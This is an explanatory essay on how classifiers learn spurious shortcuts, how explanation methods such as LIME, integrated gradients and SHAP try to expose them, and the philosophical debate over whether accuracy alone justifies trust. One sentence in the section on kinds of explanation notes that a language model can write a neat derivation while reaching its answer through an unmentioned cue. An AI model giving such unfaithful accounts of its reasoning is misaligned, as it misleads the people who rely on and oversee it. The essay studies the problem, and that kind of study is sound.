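# Explanations as evidence that a model is right for the right reasons, and what their fragility means for out-of-distribution generalisation

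## Accurate models, spurious features and explanation methods

A machine-learning classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, chooses the function from a very large family of candidates because it does well on examples that people have already labelled. The developers then measure its accuracy on a held-out test set of labelled examples that were not used in training, and they usually decide whether to put the classifier into use based on that accuracy.

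A classifier can get a high test score by relying on a spurious feature, one that merely accompanies the right answer. Explanation methods give an account of what in the input, the training data or the model led to an output, and developers use them to find out which features a model relies on. When an explanation picks out the features an expert would use, many people also take it as a reason to expect good performance in settings where nobody has tested the model. They do this because test scores alone do not establish how the model will perform there.

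### What a test score guarantees

Take a classifier *h* that somebody has fixed before looking at the test set. Its true error rate, L(h), is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from some probability distribution. Its measured error rate, L̂(h,S), is the share of mistakes it makes on a test set S of *n* examples from that same distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives the link between them from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

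$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat{L}(h,S) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.012. A classifier that errs on 6% of such a test set therefore has a true error rate of at most about 7.2%, unless the test set was among the 5% of draws for which the bound can fail. The bound holds for any classifier because the formula does not depend on how *h* arrives at its labels. It applies equally to a function that looks up which hospital took the X-ray and one that finds fluid in the lung.

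The proof needs the test examples to be independent of one another and new examples to come from the same distribution as the test set. Under those conditions any new case could just as well have landed in the test set, so the test set can stand in for it. The proof also requires that nobody used the test set to choose *h*. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, put this as a rule that a developer can use a test set only once. If a developer instead picks the best of M candidates by their test scores, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ), so with a thousand candidates the margin in the example grows from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

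No such correction exists for a change of distribution. The measured error still estimates the error on the old distribution, which is no longer the one of interest, and a larger test set only makes that estimate more precise. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. In Seldin's subtler example, the model causes the change. A program predicts congestion on a network link, the operator reroutes traffic in response, and the predictions become false. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and a model transfers if it keeps its accuracy on OOD data. A model may well transfer without the guarantee, but its test score is no longer a reason to expect that it will.

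A classifier that relies on spurious features can lose much of its accuracy on data from another source. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in old internet discussion groups. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages, 819 on each subject, where chance would give 50%. Part of the reason was that the word "Posting", which belongs to the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

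### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

"Posting" is a spurious feature, meaning that it is associated with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A core feature is related to the label for reasons that belong to the task, as the state of the lung tissue is to a diagnosis of pneumonia. Statistics alone cannot distinguish the two. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines spurious signals in much the same way and adds that a domain expert has to decide which signals are spurious.

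Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that separates photographs of waterbirds from photographs of landbirds, where the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is spurious if the purpose is to classify birds by their anatomy, but it would be the core feature, and the beak spurious, if the purpose were to classify them by habitat. The survey also separates correlations by origin. Ducks do sit on water, so even a perfectly representative dataset would contain that correlation. But if only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature, the correlation comes from how the data was collected. More careful sampling removes the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

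A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also do well on an in-distribution test set, and only some of those keep working when the data change in ways that ought not to matter. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the in-distribution test but fail after the change. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network passes the in-distribution test but does no better than chance when the shapes appear in other positions, because it had learned the positions. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the in-distribution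 test, since the moons were smaller.

The same thing happens with consequences. Geirhos and colleagues recount the case of a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had become almost perfect at identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token that showed up in the scan, and hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia. (COVID-19 X-ray models later repeated the pattern.)

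It is only partly understood why models so often learn shortcuts in training. The training objective counts only errors, so it does not penalise a model for using a shortcut to reach the right answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* collects further causes from the literature. Training tends to find simple rules first, and the background of a photograph can be simpler to detect than the shape of a bird's bill. The core feature may also be noisier than the shortcut in the training data, in which case relying on the shortcut produces fewer training errors.

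### The husky and wolf classifier

The best-known demonstration that an explanation can expose a shortcut is a small experiment in the same 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They used the early layers of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, to extract features from the photographs, then fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to those features. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

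The judges were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier had labelled a husky, and a husky in snow, labelled a wolf. The experimenters asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations marking the regions that counted towards each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, or something equivalent, as a feature the classifier might be using.

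| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The shift is large for such a small group, and the second row is more persuasive than the first. Before seeing the explanations, twelve students had guessed at snow from two mistakes, but all of them had also speculated about other patterns. With the explanations, nearly everyone settled on the right answer. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from the second look. More importantly, the experiment included no good classifier, so the first row would look the same whether students had learned to tell a bad model from a sound one or had become suspicious of any model after seeing its explanations. The husky and wolf experiment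 also did not test whether a reassuring explanation justifies trust, which is the inference that interests people who deploy models.

### Underspecification

The wolf classifier's training data strongly favoured snow as a cue. With richer data, a shortcut and a sound rule may fit equally well, and chance can determine which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. The term comes from mathematics, where a system with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions. They illustrate it with a textbook epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. In the first weeks,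 cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Many pairs of β and D fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave this way by training the same image classifier 50 times. They used ResNet-50, a standard baseline in 2020, and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the other random choices in training. On the ordinary test set, the models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The correlation between ordinary and pixelated accuracy was indistinguishable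 from zero, so nobody could have used the ordinary scores to pick the seeds that would do best on pixelated images.

Most of the loss on pixelated images was common to all 50 models, which lost about 56 points on average with a spread of only a few points. Pixelation is also an artificial test. But the spread is evidence of underspecification, because if the data alone had forced every model into the same bad rule, all 50 would have failed by about the same amount. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned a much larger network 30 times. It was far more robust on average, but its standard deviation still rose from 0.1 points on ordinary images to 1.9 on images with altered contrast. ResNet-50 and these figures are now old, but the reasoning applies to any procedure that selects models by in-distribution error alone.

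D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from a different failure, in which the spurious feature holds information that the core features lack. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink with which surgeons mark suspicious lesions. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate classifier for the training distribution has to use it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes this situation its definition of a spurious feature. Writing z for the input's parts and y for the target, it requires that

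$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

which means that somebody who already knows the core feature still learns something about y from the spurious one during training, and learns nothing from it later. The definition is exact but narrow. In the stars and moons pictures the shape settles the label completely, so position adds nothing once the shape is known, and the definition would not count position as spurious even though the network relied on it.

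When a spurious feature adds information, a model that uses the shortcut gets a higher test score. Ribeiro and colleagues removed from their religion data many of the words that would not generalise, then retrained. The held-out score fell from 94.0% to 88.6% while accuracy on the web pages rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, so a developer who chose by test score would have shipped the worse classifier. If the spurious feature is redundant, the shortcut and the sound rule score the same. In both cases, choosing between them takes other evidence, and explanation methods are the obvious candidate.

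### Kinds of explanation

Most explanation methods in use are feature attributions, which score each part of an input (a pixel, a region, a word) for its contribution to the output. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for one class on the input x, and x_i is the i-th part of x.

The oldest of these for image networks takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input:

$$s_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

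A high value means that a tiny change to pixel i would change the class score a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) displayed these values as an image called a saliency map, in which the pixels that matter most for the class stand out. This method can miss important features because it only measures the effect of tiny changes. When a model is very confident, its output has often levelled off, so small changes to even a decisive feature have hardly any effect.

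Integrated gradients deal with that by adding up gradients along a path. The method, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts at a baseline input x′ which stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

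If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, the plain gradient at x = 2 is zero, as though x were irrelevant. The integrated gradient from a baseline of 0 is 1, which is the whole output. Integrated gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, a property called completeness. Two networks that compute the same function also get identical scores, even if they are built differently. Several proofs derive integrated gradients uniquely from sets of such axioms, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The choice of baseline also affects the scores. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0 and scores zero, whatever its role.

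LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced and used on the wolves. It needs no access to the model's internals. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, records the model's output on each copy, and fits a simple model g to the results, with the copies that most resemble the original counting most:

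$$\xi(x) = \underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here z is an altered copy, z′ lists the patches it keeps, π_x(z) measures its closeness to the original, G is the set of simple models (usually linear ones), and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. The weights of g are the scores. The explanations LIME can give depend on the pieces it switches on and off. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention that no selection of patches could explain a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro".

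Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. With d features, and v(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known, feature i receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

its average contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed. Suppose a classifier answers "wolf" if it detects either snow or a wolf's muzzle, and a picture contains both. Removing one of them at a time changes nothing, so a method that works by single removals would score both at zero. Their Shapley values are one half each. Computing the sum exactly takes a number of terms that doubles with each added feature, so the widely used SHAP software relies on approximations.

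Concept scores ask about a property that a person has named, such as "stripes" or "hospital tag". In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user collects examples of the concept and some random inputs, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two by the activity they cause in a chosen layer of the network. The direction at right angles to the dividing plane, v_C, represents the concept. If a(x) is the layer's activity and h_k the function that turns it into a score for class k, then

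$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \text{the share of inputs } x \text{ in class } k \text{ for which } \nabla h_k(a(x))\cdot v_C > 0,$$

that is, the share for which a little more of the concept would raise the class score. Somebody has to think of the concept first.

Influential training examples shift attention from the input to the data. For a given prediction, the method ranks the training examples by how much each of them affected it. Retraining the model without each example in turn would be hopelessly slow, so influence functions estimate the effect from derivatives:

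$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

Here ℓ is the loss (the training objective's measure of error) on an example, θ is the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means that giving the training example z more weight would reduce the loss on the test case. If the most helpful training examples for a wolf prediction were all snowy landscapes, that would be a reason to suspect that the model relies on snow.

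Accounts of internal mechanisms are meant to describe the model's computation itself. A mechanism is a set of internal components that together carry out an identifiable step of that computation, such as detecting a curve or copying an earlier word. There is no single formula for finding one. Researchers propose what a group of components does and then test the proposal by intervening. They run the model on one input, overwrite the activity of those components with values recorded on another input, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

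A language model can also explain its answer in words, by writing out steps of reasoning first. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the steps can affect the answer. But nothing ensures that they describe everything that affected it. A model can write a neat derivation and still reach its answer through some cue in the question that the derivation doesn't mention.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

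People judge all these explanations by two standards that are easily confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how well it matches what a knowledgeable person thinks the reasons should be.

The wolf classifier shows that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful. An explanation that highlights the snow in a picture of a husky is faithful, since the classifier did answer "wolf" when it found snow, but implausible, since no zoologist would identify a wolf that way. An explanation of the same prediction that highlighted the muzzle and ears would satisfy a zoologist but be false. Viewers can tell that something is wrong with the classifier because the faithful explanation is implausible, and they would miss the problem if they saw only the plausible one. Plausibility is therefore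 a poor standard for choosing between explanation methods. A method that neatly outlined the animal in every photograph would always seem plausible, but it would never reveal a shortcut.

People can judge whether an explanation is plausible just by looking at it, but a plausible explanation can increase their trust in a classifier even when its answer is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues remarked on this effect when Inception mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Judging whether an explanation is faithful is harder because it requires independent knowledge of what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues obtained this knowledge by training classifiers simple enough to read, which used at most ten words for any one book or film review, and then checked how many of those words each explanation method recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This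 is good evidence that LIME is faithful to such classifiers, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to a deep network, which has no short list of words to check against and may not behave linearly even near a single input.

LIME is designed only for local fidelity, which means agreement with the model near the input being explained, and most other attributions also concern one prediction at a time. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how well such explanations generalise to claims about the whole model, using a classifier of film reviews. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 and the word "for" a score of −0.02, which suggests that the classifier relies on strongly positive words and ignores filler. But when they tested the rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48, it held for 3.1% of such words. To make it hold for 90%, they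 had to widen the range to −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be informative. An explanation may therefore be faithful to one prediction and still mislead a reader who takes it as a description of the model. It may also be fragile, changing a great deal after a small alteration that leaves the prediction the same.

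## What it means to be right for the right reasons

Developers look at explanations to find out whether a model is right for the right reasons. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if its decision rules generalise well and agree with what experts in the field know. A model can meet either of these two conditions without the other, since a rule that no expert would recognise may keep working on new data, and one that every expert endorses may fail on a new group of patients. Because the definition includes good generalisation, nobody can use it to infer that a model generalises well without having already established that it does. Four narrower definitions avoid this problem, and a model can meet one of them while failing another.

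### Four definitions

The easiest to check is expert agreement: an explanation of the model's output highlights the features that an expert would choose. Ross and colleagues turned this into a training objective. An annotator marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training adds a penalty when the gradient explanation gives those parts weight:

$$\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^{2}$$

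x_nd is part d of training example n, A_nd is 1 if the annotator marked that part and 0 if not, ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Experts agree or disagree with the explanation, so their agreement is evidence about the model only if the explanation is faithful.

An expert may also have no grounds for choosing between two rules, because neither is wrong. Ross and colleagues made two classes of five-by-five-pixel images. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule was enough to classify an image. The network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it, and switched to the top-row rule when they penalised it for relying on the corners.

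Invariance is a condition on a model's behaviour. The output must not change when only irrelevant features change. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) defines it using pairs of inputs, X(z) and X(z′), that differ only because an irrelevant property has been set to z in one and z′ in the other. The model f must satisfy f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all such pairs. Ross and colleagues produced a clear failure of invariance by adding a small grey square to one corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Their network had reached 96% test accuracy on the ordinary digits, but it reached only 55% on the digits with squares. A model must also be accurate, since a classifier that labels every photograph "wolf" is invariant to every change in its input.

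A third definition requires the model to carry out a correct procedure for the task. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) distinguishes output accuracy, which concerns the final results, from procedural accuracy, which concerns the steps. A program that adds by carrying digits and one that looks up sums in a stored table both ignore the font the numbers are typed in. They give the same answers for every sum in the table, but only the first can add longer numbers. This definition works well for arithmetic, where people know a correct procedure. It is much harder to apply to diagnosing X-rays, because nobody can write down all the steps a good radiologist follows.

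Under the last definition, a model is right for the right reasons if a user who relies on its output can know that the output is true. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) proposes this as a requirement for trusting a model. Whether a model meets it also depends on the setting, so the same classifier can meet it in one hospital but not in another.

### The argument from knowledge

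Vandenburgh uses "trusting a model" to mean treating its output as enough reason to believe it, without further inquiry. Many philosophers hold that people should believe or act on something only if they know it. If they are right, a model deserves this trust only when its users can know that its outputs are true, and a model's accuracy does not guarantee that they can know this.

Vandenburgh supports the last step with two standard cases from the theory of knowledge. In the first, somebody looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and by chance it is 8:14. The person has a good reason to believe the clock, because clocks are usually right, but does not know the time, because the display has no connection with it. In the second, a court has to decide whether the Blue Bus company caused a crash. The company runs 80% of the buses in the city, so blaming it for every bus crash would be right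 about four times in five. The court still does not know that a Blue Bus was involved, and most people would think it wrong to stop looking for witnesses.

The bus case is the closer parallel to a classifier that uses a shortcut, because the luck lies in how the belief was formed. Some X-ray classifiers for COVID-19, for example, relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh also mentions a disease that 2% of patients have. A model that never diagnoses it is right 98% of the time, even though its answer doesn't depend on whether the patient has the disease.

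The safety condition explains what the two cases lack. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Philosophers make this precise with possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been, some of them closer to the actual world than others. If w is the actual world, x_w the input there and y_w the correct label, then the output f(x_w) is safe when

$$\text{for every } w' \text{ with } d(w,w')<\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x_{w'})=f(x_w):\quad y_{w'}=f(x_{w'}),$$

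where d measures how different two worlds are and ε is the limit of what counts as close. The belief about the time is unsafe because a minute later the clock would still have shown 8:14. The belief about the bus is unsafe because another company could easily have caused the crash, and the statistics would have been the same.

Nobody has a formula for d. Vandenburgh points out that it can't be the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, most pixels would have changed, but the world would hardly have differed. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, no pixel would differ from the sick patient's scan, but the world would differ in many ways. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is close when it is probable enough in the place where people use the model. If a COVID-19 detector mistakes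 SARS for COVID-19, its diagnoses can be safe where SARS is almost absent, but even its correct diagnoses are unsafe where SARS is common, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same output. Similarly, in the philosopher Alvin Goldman's well-known example, a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades does not know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade.

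The weakest premise is that people should act only on what they know. A doctor can reasonably order a biopsy on a 10% chance of cancer, and a user who treats a model's output as a probability does not need to know that the output is true. The argument therefore applies mainly where people accept outputs as fact. Grote and colleagues also leave open whether such conditions are compatible with good statistical practice.

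### An irrelevant input that does no harm

Vandenburgh uses a very small model to show that an output can be safe without having a clean explanation. The task is to report x, which is 0 or 1. The model also receives y, which is also 0 or 1 but is irrelevant to the task. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is greater than 0.5. The table lists every possible input, and its last two columns show integrated gradients for z, with x = 0 and y = 0 as the baseline.

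| x | y | z | Output | Correct? | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | Yes | 1.15 | 0.15 |

When the explanation is of z, the model fails expert agreement on the last input, because the irrelevant y receives 0.15 of the total of 1.3. Shapley values for the final output would give y a score of zero, because that output equals x on every row. The model passes invariance if "output" means the final answer, which never changes with y, but fails if it means z, which rises from 1 to 1.3.

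Whether the model carries out a correct procedure depends on how strict the standard is. It reaches the right answer from every input, but it computes a product that the task does not need. Counting that as a mistake seems too strict, since a clerk who adds up a column twice has not made a mistake either. The model meets the knowledge definition most clearly. Its output is never false on any input, so every output is safe, and a user who has gone through the table can know that.

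Changing the formula slightly, to z = x + 0.6y, lets y cause an error, because the model now outputs 1 when x is 0 and y is 1. If the test data contain no such input, this model and Vandenburgh's both score 100%, and an explanation of the input with x = 1 and y = 1 gives y some of the credit in both. Telling them apart requires testing them with x = 0 and y = 1. Vandenburgh recommends treating an odd feature in an explanation as a reason to construct inputs on which that feature might cause an error, not as proof that it does.

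Even in the original model, y is harmless only because x is exactly 0 or 1. If x were a measurement with a value of 0.45, the model would output 0 when y is 0 but 1 when y is 1, since 0.45 × 1.3 = 0.585. A model that has been safe on every input so far can therefore be unsafe on a new kind of input.

### Hard cases for the word "spurious"

Judging whether a model is right for the right reasons usually requires somebody to have sorted the features into relevant and irrelevant ones. A relevant feature need not cause the label. A barometer reading does not cause storms, but it predicts them wherever low pressure brings bad weather, and a model that used it would transfer to any such place with a working barometer. Requiring causation would also rule out good medical evidence, such as fluid in the lung, which is an effect of pneumonia. Whether a feature will keep predicting the label on new data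 depends on how easily the link between them could break. Vandenburgh notes that a classifier that tells gulls from warblers by the presence of water could be very reliable in the real world. Its answers are still unsafe, because a warbler can easily turn up beside water.

The link between a feature and the outcome can also break because people use the model. Ross and colleagues describe a model of readmission risk for pneumonia patients that learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had given patients with asthma better care from the start, so the correlation was real. As long as that care stays the same, asthma is a useful feature for forecasting readmissions. But if a hospital used the forecasts to decide who needs care, it would withdraw the treatment that produced the correlation. Whether a feature is sound or spurious can thus depend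 on how the model is used.

Clinicians themselves rely on proxies. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) gives the example that an explanation for a prediction of kidney failure might cite a high creatinine level. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys stop removing it. It does not cause the failure, and a muscular person can have a raised level with healthy kidneys. Doctors accept it because they understand the link and know the exceptions, but a model may have learned only the link. Many diseases have no known biomarker, and Grote argues that it can then be hard to tell whether a relationship is causally relevant or spurious. If a saliency map highlights a region that no clinician uses, the model may have picked up an artefact or found a pattern that doctors have missed.

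The hardest features to classify are patterns that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. In a famous case, an image network labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers took such errors for flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the altered patterns carry real information about the label. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if

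$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst small alteration δ that an adversary may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. To find out whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary pictures and chose a new class for each one at random. They altered each picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to the new class, then labelled it with that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The visible content of the training pictures had almost no relation to their labels, so the network must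 have learned from patterns that people cannot see.

This finding limits what we can conclude when experts agree with an explanation. If a model uses patterns that people can't see, a faithful explanation will look meaningless to them, so one that looks plausible must leave out part of what the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people unless the model is trained differently.

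The test pictures came from the original distribution, so results on them don't settle whether the patterns are spurious. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares this problem with one that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised. Call something grue if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours after t. Goodman thought that people prefer "green" only because they are used to it. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that served their ancestors well. Buckner points out that this is a reason to trust the features people notice, but not to expect other features to fail.

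Buckner proposes asking which of the patterns are artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph is a good sign of a bright light, but the camera produces it, and a different lens may produce none. Researchers have no general theory for identifying such artefacts in neural networks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a partial classification of non-robust features. Some respond to small patterns that seem meaningless on their own but are linked to visible ones, and others respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to anything visible. The first kind is more likely to survive a change of dataset. Some adversarial examples don't involve predictive features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that only exploit blind spots in one set of trained weights "adversarial bugs".

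Vandenburgh argues that a model can provide knowledge without being able to withstand every adversary. People can know that an animal is a zebra even though someone could have painted a mule to look like one. A model's vulnerability to adversarial examples makes its outputs unsafe only where such attacks are likely.

### The reliabilist objection

Many philosophers think that a model's reasons do not matter once people have established that it is accurate where they use it. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this view to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than any person could check. It borrows Goldman's example of an espresso machine. One good cup from an unreliable machine is no reason to expect another,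 but if the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whether or not the drinker understands how the machine works.

Durán and Formanek do not ask for blind trust. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree;
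- the record of earlier successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

Researchers must also be able to give reasons for thinking that these checks are themselves reliable.

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people want interpretable models as a means to other ends, such as justification or preventing discrimination, and that they can often achieve those ends in other ways. An account of what happens inside a network may not even be the right kind of explanation. Krishnan compares it, in a passage quoted in Pedeferri's summary of the paper (2021), to a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing.

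People already trust human experts in this way. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) retells the story of an expert bird-watcher who recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher at a glance but cannot fully explain how. A novice who guesses the same name is equally correct but has no justification. *Trust in AI* (2022) gives the example of bettors who back chess players on their past results without following their reasoning. Grote reports the philosopher Alex John London's argument that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they do not understand, on the strength of trials showing that the drugs work, and that they should judge models by the same standard.

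The objection is right when the test examples come from the setting where the model will be used. The statistical guarantee for the test score then holds whatever features the model relies on, and an explanation that highlights something odd does not change the measured error rate.

### Replies to reliabilism

The condition "in the setting of use" is hard to satisfy. Grote replies to London that researchers often apply the results of drug trials to ordinary practice, but that a model's accuracy may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Smart and colleagues, who largely accept reliabilism as an account of justified belief, describe a similar failure in nature. Dragonflies find water by its polarised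 light. This works well until they meet a pool of oil, which polarises light more strongly than water does, and they land in it and get stuck.

A reliabilist can answer that people should validate the model again in each new setting. That is good advice, but it requires labelled cases from the new setting, and there may be none before the model goes into use. Explanations are most attractive when there are no such cases, and a reliabilist's only substitutes for explanations are then the other sources on Durán and Formanek's list.

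Reliability is also an average, which can mislead, as it does for the model that never diagnoses the rare disease. A reliabilist can fix this by measuring errors separately for sick and healthy patients, but disagreements over single cases are harder to resolve. When a doctor and a model recommend different treatments, reliabilism seems to imply trusting whichever is right more often. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that this is not yet enough to settle such conflicts.

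Durán no longer treats accuracy as sufficient. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate people who were wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Given a random photograph from each group, it had a 95.4% chance of ranking the two correctly. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had not just memorised the photographs. Durán holds that its output still gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the model does not take into account. He therefore asks for evidence that a model fits the relevant science and has survived criticism by other researchers, in addition to technical performance. This evidence still comes from outside the model, but it covers much of what people meant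 by right reasons.

Two further criticisms concern how to establish reliability. Grote finds the conditions too vague to apply, and notes that one formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, which is very easy to meet if the unreliable one is poor. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that every estimate of a model's error rests on assumptions that data alone cannot justify, because infinitely many models fit any set of data and differ elsewhere. Scorzato infers that nobody can plausibly assess a model's reliability unless it is interpretable. That conclusion seems too strong for tests within a single stable setting, where the main assumption is about how the data were collected. It is more convincing for predictions about new settings, which need some assumption about what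 will stay the same.

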